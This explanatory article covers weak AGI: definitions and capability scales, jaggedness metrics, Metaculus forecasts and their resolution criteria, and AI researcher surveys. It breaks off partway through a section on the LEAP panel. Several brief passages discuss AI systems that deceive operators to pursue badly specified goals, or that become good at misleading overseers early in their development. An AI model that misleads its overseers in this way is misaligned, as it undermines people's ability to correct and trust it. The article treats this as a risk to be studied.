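# Weaker-than-human general AI in the late 2020s: forecasts, effects on work, and alignment

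## What counts as weaker-than-human general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Weak AGI is a single system that handles a wide range of cognitive tasks but falls short of skilled experts in many of them. Three claims about weak AGI are often made together. The first is that such systems will exist by about 2030. The second is that people will first notice them as a shock to certain jobs, not to the whole economy at once. The third is that whether developers can make these systems reliably do what people intend matters more than how many jobs the systems disrupt.

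One of these claims can be true while another is false. Weak AGI could arrive when forecast but affect few jobs, for example because firms adopt it slowly. Jobs could also be lost to software too specialised to count as general. Someone can think reliability matters most but doubt the forecast date.

A task is a single piece of work, such as reconciling an account, and an occupation is the set of tasks that make up a job. Automation means AI does a task in place of a worker, while augmentation means AI helps the worker do it. A system can therefore automate several tasks in an occupation without eliminating it. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A median forecast is the date by which forecasters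 give an event a 50% chance of having happened, so a median of 2030 leaves a 50% chance that it happens later or never.

### What "weak" means

Weak AGI handles a wide range of tasks, many of them with mediocre results, whereas narrow AI does one clearly scoped thing, sometimes extremely well. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), gives AlphaFold as an example of a system that is both narrow and superhuman, because it predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than the world's top scientists. Authors sometimes disagree about whether a product is narrow or general. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists ChatGPT with Siri and Alexa as narrow, while noting that some people think current models are already past that stage. Morris and colleagues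 had classed ChatGPT as general, at the lowest level, in 2023.

The "weak" in weak AGI refers only to how well a system performs, so a system could qualify whether or not it understands anything. The philosopher John Searle used "weak AI" in a different sense. In 1980 he described "strong AI" as the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, with understanding of its own, and weak AI as the more modest view that the computer is a useful tool for studying minds. Morris and colleagues defend defining AGI by performance on practical grounds, since scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine but can measure what it does.

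Definitions of AGI vary a good deal. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thinks of AGI as "like a moment in time" (quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*).

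### The Levels of AGI scale

Morris and colleagues try to put these definitions on one scale. They grade systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (whether it does one kind of task or many).

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | Calculator software | Crowd work through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
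| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

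From the Competent level upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. To be Competent at writing English, for example, a system must match the median person who is literate and fluent in English. A general system earns a level by meeting its threshold on most cognitive tasks, and it may do far better on some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but handled most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, at the Emerging level, which made them Emerging AGI overall. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that systems from around 2024 still rated no higher, but neither rating covers the models of 2026.

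Weak AGI falls in the upper part of the scale's Emerging level. A system stays at that level until it matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, so a weak AGI is already Competent or better on a large and growing share of tasks, but not yet on most of them. A system that had only just reached Competent could reasonably be called weak AGI too, because it would still perform worse than experts in many fields.

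Other definitions of AGI fall at different levels of the scale. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because generality is what counts. Morris and colleagues place this definition at Emerging. They place Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, at Competent, and OpenAI's economic definition at Exceptional. Two forecasters who both say "AGI by 2030" may therefore mean systems three levels apart, so it helps to know each forecaster's definition before considering the date.

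The scale is much more exact about performance than about breadth. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks that make up generality or specify what share of them a system must pass, though they guess that the share is very high and probably not 100%. They insist that the list include metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the scale's treatment of generality as all or nothing. They propose graded levels instead, one of which requires an agent to operate successfully across the majority of human cognitive domains. Grading breadth is arguably more important than grading performance for a concept like weak AGI, which is mostly about being broad but incomplete. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem in its question on "weakly general AI" by naming particular tests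 in its resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling the question.

### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a percentage instead of levels. A score of 100% means that a system matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is how the paper defines AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues base the structure of their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists developed over more than a century by studying which test results rise and fall together. General intelligence is at the top, with a set of broad abilities beneath it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how the theory becomes a test for machines. A standard list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew has sixteen broad abilities;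 Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory ones and form ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, divided among its narrow abilities. General knowledge, for example, gives 2 points each to common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Its questions range from what happens to a glass bottle dropped on a concrete floor to the aims of the Congress of Vienna.

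| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

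The total more than doubled between the two models, but scores in three domains did not change. Memory storage stayed at zero, meaning neither model could retain new information from recent experience. Retrieval, which includes avoiding "hallucinations", or confident false statements, stayed at 4 points. The website of *A Definition of AGI* gives scores for only these two models, so 57% is a 2025 score, not an estimate for the systems of late 2026.

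The framework's domains come from outside AI research, which makes it harder to tailor the test to a preferred verdict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits the framework for this because its proponents cannot revise the underlying theory. That may be a little generous, since McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is a co-author of the framework. The audit also lists the choices that remain, including the weights, the rule for adding up scores, the adaptation of human tests to machines and the conditions under which a model may use memory. Equal weighting rewards breadth, and other weights would give different totals from the same test results. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure the abilities of an educated person, not valuable professional know-how, and that the score does not directly predict automation. GPT-5's score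 of 57% is therefore not an estimate of the share of work it could do.

### Why one number misdescribes real systems

GPT-5 scores 57% overall, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for memory storage. A system that earned 5.7 points in every domain would have the same total but very different abilities. A future system could score 90% and still be unable to remember yesterday's instructions, which in a person would be a medical problem. The usual term in AI for this uneven ability is "jaggedness", meaning that one system can beat the best humans at some tasks and fail at others that ordinary workers do.

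Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each task they take the model's score x, the human average μ and the human standard deviation σ (the typical spread of people around the average), and compute

z = (x − μ) / σ

They cap z at, for example, 3 in either direction, so that one wildly superhuman result cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the capped z-values across all N tasks:

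J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where z̄ is their average. An index of zero means that the model stands in the same relation to people on every task, whether it is uniformly better or uniformly worse.

The paper's worked example uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, the model scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24. That is 1.99 standard deviations above average, or roughly the top 3% of a strong field. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below. These results give an index of 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human average on the same two tests, and the index falls to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, and the paper presents the numbers only as an illustration. The example shows how quickly a particular weakness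 can disappear, which is why a list of things AI cannot do should include the date it was written.

A more recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. About 500 members of the public took part in the human testing, and people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports scores for OpenAI's flagship model in two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where it carried forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% in a harness that uses features designed by OpenAI, where its hidden reasoning also carried over from one request to the next. In this second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.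 ARC Prize says it had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

The comparison is with ordinary members of the public, not the best players, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals and the world mostly does not. The 37-point gap between the harnesses seems at least as interesting as the higher score. It suggests that much of Astra's difficulty was in retaining its own reasoning, which would fit the older models' zeros for memory storage, although the games do not test memory on its own. Oddly, in the standard harness Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and only 17.5% on the "low" reasoning setting. Any single figure for the model's ability therefore depends on the harness and reasoning setting used.

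The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes systems that match or exceed experts on many benchmarks but lose track of multi-step projects after simple errors and still produce false statements. Either would be a serious fault in an office worker. The report also says that AI systems could not do housework through robots. That matters for the labour market, but it does not count against weak AGI, since most definitions leave out physical tasks. These findings describe early 2026, before Astra.

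People's abilities are uneven too, but *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that competent adults notice their weak spots and work around them. It discusses a model that kept failing at a chess endgame problem. The model could have written a short program to check whether its positions were valid, but did not. On this view, models lack metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and this makes their failures hard for people to predict. Helen Toner similarly observes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that models keep getting better and that the things they remain bad at are confusing.

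*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows why it is hard to decide whether to rely on an AI with uneven abilities. It represents the truth as a rough, wandering line. The AI knows the line's height only at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its answers are good near a known point and poor in the middle of a long gap. Users care about the error on their own question but usually see only an average for the whole system. They also meet more error than they might expect, because a question is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. (If the points fall at random, the gap around a random question is on average twice as long as the average gap.) More training adds points and raises average quality, but gaps remain. The model is deliberately simple, with one dimension and an AI that interpolates perfectly, but its main lesson seems sound, which is that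 users cannot infer from a better average that a particular answer is safe.

As a result, measurement is moving from single levels to profiles of separate abilities. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose testing systems on ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and reporting the share of people the system outperforms on each. They have not yet published scores for real models. Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which is an easier standard than the skilled adults of the 2023 scale, so a system could pass the median of this group and still fall below the median of skilled adults. They add that such profiles cannot replace trials on actual work. The profiles also omit a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured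 by how long those tasks take skilled humans.

### Which troubles belong to which level

Unevenness also matters for the claims about jobs and alignment. Morris and colleagues attach risks to their levels in a way that at first seems to weaken both claims. They expect job displacement to become a structural problem at Expert AGI, which is above weak AGI. They place the most extreme dangers, such as a system that deceives its operators to pursue a badly specified goal, mostly at Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. Below Expert, they think the risks come more from how people use the systems.

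Those assignments suit a system that is about equally good at everything, but *Levels of AGI* predicts more uneven systems. It says that an Emerging system may perform at the Competent or even the Expert level on some tasks, and that people may then give it more autonomy on those tasks. It also warns that the order in which skills arrive could matter for safety, for example if a system became strong at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. An occupation made up of the tasks a model does best could thus face expert-level competition from a system that is only Emerging overall. Alignment could suffer from the same unevenness, since a model might become good at misleading its overseers well before it matched a median office worker overall. METR likewise expects that the severe risks of AGI could appear to a lesser degree in weaker systems.

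## Forecasting platforms: the Metaculus question on weakly general AI

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast future events. In January 2020 a user opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which has become one of the longest-running public forecasts of weak AGI. Each forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of possible dates. Metaculus combines the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and publishes the median. About 1,800 people had taken part by 2026, competing for points rather than money. The question can stay open until 2200.

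### What would settle the question

The resolution criteria describe four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person should find easy. An AI system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
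- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the picture and the standard controls alone, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play.

According to The Decoder, a single "unified" system must do all of this and be able to explain how it works. For example, it should be able to talk through its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. A developer therefore could not meet the criteria by bundling a chatbot with a separate game-playing program. Metaculus would accept either a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement from a developer that its system can do everything on the list.

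### Whether any system has met the criteria

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize, a contest based on this test, offered a silver medal for a program that judges could not distinguish from a person in a text conversation. No program ever won the silver medal.

The best evidence that a language model could pass comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 284 people, some of them students and the rest from an online panel. In each round, a judge chatted by text with another participant and an AI system at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, the latter statistically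 indistinguishable from an even split. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was picked 23% of the time, and the older GPT-4o 21%.

Both of the successful models were told to play, roughly, a shy young adult who knows internet slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama to 38%. The test also lasted only five minutes, and the judges were not experts in detecting machines. A judge could, for example, ask for help making a chemical weapon, and most commercial models would reveal themselves by how they refused. The result is good evidence that a model can pass an ordinary Turing test, but it is less clear that one would "reliably" pass the Loebner version.

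Newer models are presumably better at this, but there is little sign that anyone has checked. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses GPT-6 Astra against tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence over the decades, but for the Turing test it lists only evidence from earlier GPT models.

**Winograd schemas.** This is the least disputable of the question's criteria. A typical schema is "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The reader has to say what "it" means, and the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". Researchers found that models could do well on the original few hundred schemas by using word associations, so they built WinoGrande, a much larger set designed to remove such shortcuts. People score about 94% on it. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023, and Google reported 90.9% for PaLM 2 two months later.

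**SAT mathematics.** OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, around the 89th percentile. This is above the 75th percentile that Metaculus requires, which was a score of 600 in 2016. Metaculus also requires the model to work from images of the exam pages, but OpenAI supplied the questions as text and added images only where a question needed them. Later models read photographed pages easily. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is a bigger obstacle. Practice exams are widely available online, and AI companies do not publish their training data, so a model could be far better at mathematics than the question requires and still fail this condition.

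In the 1984 game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding skulls and pits. Points are so rare that a program learning by trial and error rarely learns whether it is making progress. DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human baseline on the game in 2020, but only after training on billions of frames. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames. Agent57 also could not use language, so it could not have attempted the other three tests.

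Metaculus users have long expected some program to master Montezuma's Revenge. In 2018, Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017) closed to new forecasts with an estimate of June 2019. A later question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), set a limit of 30 minutes, far stricter than the weak AGI question's 100 hours, and at one point its 61 forecasters had a median of January 2026. A specialised game-playing program could satisfy either question, but the weak AGI question requires the same system to hold a conversation and sit an exam.

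General-purpose models were poor at games until recently. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* reports that Operator, an OpenAI agent that works a computer by looking at the screen, struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours in trials. The post says the Metaculus question "seems resolved in spirit since 2020" and attributes the delay to one game.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra played *Montezuma's Revenge* in a set-up that paused the game while the model worked out its moves. The pauses may disqualify such a run, because the game requires well-timed jumps and pausing removes much of that difficulty. However, the criterion refers to the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which could mean time on the game's own clock. To count, a run would also have to reach all 24 rooms from the picture alone. The word "learn" raises another doubt, because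 a language model's training data probably includes guides to the game.

A better-documented run of a different game illustrates these problems. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra play *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game. A tool paused the game while Astra thought, then let it run while carrying out Astra's chosen moves. The run took about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls, and the edited video without the pauses lasts about two hours. Both times are well under 100 hours, so whether pauses count might not matter in practice. But Astra also received data on its character's position, which the Atari criterion would not allow. CozyBlaze said people should not treat the run as a benchmark.

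**One system.** The evidence for the separate criteria comes from four different systems (GPT-4.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Astra). AGI Society raises the same difficulty about a proposed proof of a famous mathematics problem, which OpenAI attributed to an unreleased model stronger than Astra. One of a company's models can't necessarily do what another can. A leading model of late 2026 could probably pass the first three tests if someone ran them carefully, apart from the clause about training data, but its success at the game is more doubtful.

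The question appears to be unresolved, because Metaculus still showed a live forecast in what is probably the most recent copy of its question list.

### The community median since 2020

Archived copies of the question page show how the forecast changed, but the date an archive stored a copy is not always the date of the forecast on it. The number of forecasters only goes up, so this number helps put the copies in order.

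| Date of forecast | Median | Dates with a 25% and a 75% chance | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | | | The Decoder |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | | | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | | | The Decoder |
| Before July 2025 | 12 November 2027 | December 2025, June 2032 | 1,516 | Metaculus |
| Before July 2025 | 21 October 2027 | December 2025, March 2032 | 1,523 | Metaculus |
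| Before July 2025 | 11 December 2026 | September 2025, October 2029 | 1,554 | Metaculus |
| By July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025, May 2030 | 1,663 | Metaculus |
| By August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026, June 2030 | 1,674 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | | About 1,700 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | | | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | | About 1,800 | Metaculus |
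| Undated, probably the newest | 3 September 2027 | September 2026, November 2029 | About 1,800 | Metaculus |

The median forecast changed most between about 2022 and 2023, when it moved nearly 17 years earlier. Since then it has stayed within a range of about three years. The median date was as early as 18 October 2025 when a user of Manifold, a play-money betting site, opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*

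The last row's date is uncertain. Comment counts on the list place it after mid-March 2026, and it is probably later than the July figure, but the list doesn't confirm that. If it is later, the median date has moved almost a year earlier since July, perhaps in response to Astra. If it is earlier, August 2028 is the newest median, and the date was still moving later.

Both medians fall before 2030. The undated forecast gives a 75% chance that a system will meet the criteria by November 2029. It therefore supports the claim that weak AGI will probably exist by about 2030, but leaves a one-in-four chance of a later date. The forecasters chose to take part and are not a representative group of experts. Surveys of experts mostly concern more capable systems.

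Some of the discussion around the question is not very serious. Users propose and vote on a list of "key factors" for it. In October 2025, a war over Taiwan had 27 votes and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna had 22, while a proposal about whether AI agents could reliably complete chains of more than 50 steps had one. This is a reason not to read much into small movements in the median, though it does not make the median wrong.

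### The stricter question

Metaculus has a second question on the "first general AI system", with harder tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question for play-money betting, gives the first criterion as a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test. Judges can send text, images and audio, and they have instructions to try to expose the machine. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that collects material on AI, lists the other three. The system must:

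- assemble a detailed model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari, or do something equivalent;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, with no subject below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of the problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

The model car makes the biggest difference, because it requires a robot. A system could automate all office work and still fail this question.

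The median for the stricter question was June 2033 in late October 2025, with a 25% chance by October 2028 and a 75% chance by June 2045. It was September 2032 in a copy Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026, and October 2032 in July 2026. The undated list that gives September 2027 for weakly general AI has 8 November 2030 as the Metaculus date for the stricter question. The Manifold copy of the question has shown an expected date in 2036, but that is an average rather than a median, so a small chance of a very late date makes it later.

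Neither question tests sustained professional work. The Atari criterion allows up to 100 hours of play, but only on a single game. The stricter Turing test lasts two hours, and the exam questions take minutes. An AI could pass all of them and still be unable to complete a project that takes several weeks, which is a large part of most professional jobs. Companies could also build very powerful systems that never satisfy the criteria because nobody gives them a robot or asks them to pretend to be human. Both medians are therefore rather poor guides to when AI will affect work.

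### Why the date moved later as systems improved

Between late October 2025 and late July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved from October 2027 to August 2028. Because the date moved back about ten months over a nine-month period, it stayed about two years away. The later date therefore doesn't indicate much growth in pessimism, at a time when models were improving quickly.

This is what would happen if forecasters thought that the question had the same chance of resolving every month. Call that chance p. The median is then m months away, where

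(1 − p)^m = 1/2

A median of 24 months corresponds to a constant monthly probability p of about 2.8%. If a month passes and nothing happens, p is unchanged and the median is still 24 months away. The median date therefore moves a month later, even though no one has become more pessimistic about AI.

Better models should have a better chance of passing the tests each month, so it is puzzling that p did not rise. Over the same nine months, the median for the stricter question moved about eight months earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032. Forecasters on the same platform were apparently becoming more optimistic about AI in general while pushing back the date for the easier question. The most likely cause is something specific to the easier question, and the obvious candidate is its detailed resolution criteria.

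Some forecasters probably began by predicting when their own idea of weak AGI would arrive, then paid more attention to the exact criteria after impressive models came out and the question stayed open. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 stood at 29% at one point. A trader who bet against it cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system, neither of which concerns whether AI is useful or broadly capable.

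Nobody has much reason to run the tests, either. AI companies compete on coding, science and office work, and they would gain little from showing that a flagship model can explore an old Atari game. Showing that a model can convincingly imitate a human might even be bad publicity. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so no regular event offers that kind of Turing test. To prove that a model's training data stayed within the limit on SAT exams, a company would have to disclose the data or train a model specially.

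A company could avoid most of this by stating credibly that its system meets the criteria, but the most prominent claims have been much vaguer. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that it had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither named a definition or a test.

Using expert judgement instead of exact criteria would also cause problems. The Manifold market was due to resolve according to whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived, and one user declined to bet because he thought such experts were biased. Exact criteria allow everyone to check the answer, but they can go out of date. The Metaculus criteria were written in 2020, before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed.

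### From weak AGI to superintelligence

Metaculus also asks forecasters how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In late October 2025, the median from 332 forecasters was 32.8 months. They gave a 25% chance of 9.46 months or less and a 25% chance of more than 135 months, or about 11 years. An earlier copy of the page showed a median of 42.2 months, and 19.7 months for a superintelligent "oracle", a system that only answers questions.

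These numbers matter for the claim that alignment is more important than job losses. If something far more capable replaces weak AGI within a year, there will be little time to learn how to control such systems, and the effects on jobs may hardly have begun. A gap of 11 years would allow much more time for both.

The forecasts do not fit together very well, however. Adding 32.8 months to the October 2025 median for weak AGI gives July 2030 for superintelligence. The median for the first general AI system at the time was June 2033, so superintelligence would come about three years before a system that can pass some exams, hold a two-hour conversation and build a model car. The forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, because medians do not add up exactly, far fewer people answered the companion question, and a purely cognitive superintelligence could arrive before a capable robot.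 Still, a superintelligence ought to be very good at designing robots, so three years is a long time for it to take to produce one that can build a model car. The companion question also counts time only from the date the "weak AGI" criteria are met. If an Atari game delays that date, much of the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence could pass before the count officially begins.

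## Expert surveys and how past forecasts turned out

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, whereas surveys of AI researchers invite people who work in the field, who then choose whether to reply. The best-known surveys ask about systems far more capable than weak AGI, which partly explains why their dates fall in the 2040s or later while the Metaculus medians fall before 2030.

### The AI Impacts surveys

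AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the main results.

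| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for "every task" come from a question about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider what was feasible rather than what firms would adopt. Physical tasks count, and in 2023 researchers expected wiring a house to be among the tasks that would take longest to become feasible for machines.

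Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i assigns to the milestone happening by year t, and the headline date is the year when F(t) reaches one half. This date can differ from the typical respondent's. Suppose 60 out of 100 people give a 70% chance by 2040 and the other 40 give 5%. The average is 44%, so the headline date is later than 2040, even though most of the group think the milestone will probably have happened by then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

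Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it 34 years away. The published figure of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

### Why "every task" and "every occupation" get different dates

Grace and colleagues asked a smaller random group about "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. The forecast dates for this and for machines that can do every task were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The dates should be close together, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

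Slow adoption can't be the reason, because both questions told respondents to consider feasibility only. This is easy to miss. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, describe the occupations question as also requiring economic deployment. In a later chapter they give high-level machine intelligence an easier definition, about most professions and a typical human, which is not the one AI Impacts used. Both mistakes make the gap look more reasonable than it is. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, as it openly states, and people then checked it.)

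Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. The order of the questions is one plausible cause. Before the occupations question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract. The occupations question also lacked an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

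Whatever the cause, people with a settled view of when machines will surpass humans would not change it by half a century because a question was worded differently, so neither 2042 nor 2098 deserves much weight as a date. Changes between surveys are better evidence because AI Impacts asked very similar questions each time. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024.

Sarma and colleagues mention an old suspicion that experts place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. The evidence for this comes from a limited set of predictions, and the AI Impacts results don't fit it very well. The forecast date for "every task" was 45 years away in 2016, about 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The wait shortened by 27 years in only eight years, although the last two figures do fall between 15 and 25.

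### Who replies, and what else they expect

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) put the 2023 response rate at 15% and suggested that researchers who worry little about AI were less likely to open the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates in 2023, which is somewhat reassuring, but we still don't know what the people who didn't reply believe.

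According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws from. This could make the survey's forecast dates too late. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive AI progress than staff at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more about what is coming, but they also have a financial interest in it.

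The 2023 survey has some evidence on abilities closer to weak AGI. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 specific tasks, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch, and gave 33 of them at least a 50% chance within ten years. So the same group that gave 2047 for AI doing every task expected it to do a wide range of tasks by about 2033. However, a task counted as feasible if a top laboratory could build a system for it within a year, so a different system could do each task, whereas weak AGI has to be a single system.

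AI Impacts also asks about risk, and in 2024 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. When respondents considered scenarios for the next thirty years, 46% had substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals, compared with around 70% for growing inequality. This is some evidence against the claim that alignment matters more than jobs, but it is not decisive. Inequality is a broader worry than job loss, and people can be more concerned about a likely harm while believing that a less likely one would be far worse.

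### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. It compares them with members of the public and with "superforecasters", people who have very good records on earlier forecasting questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For this survey, AGI meant a commercially available AI system that:

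- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

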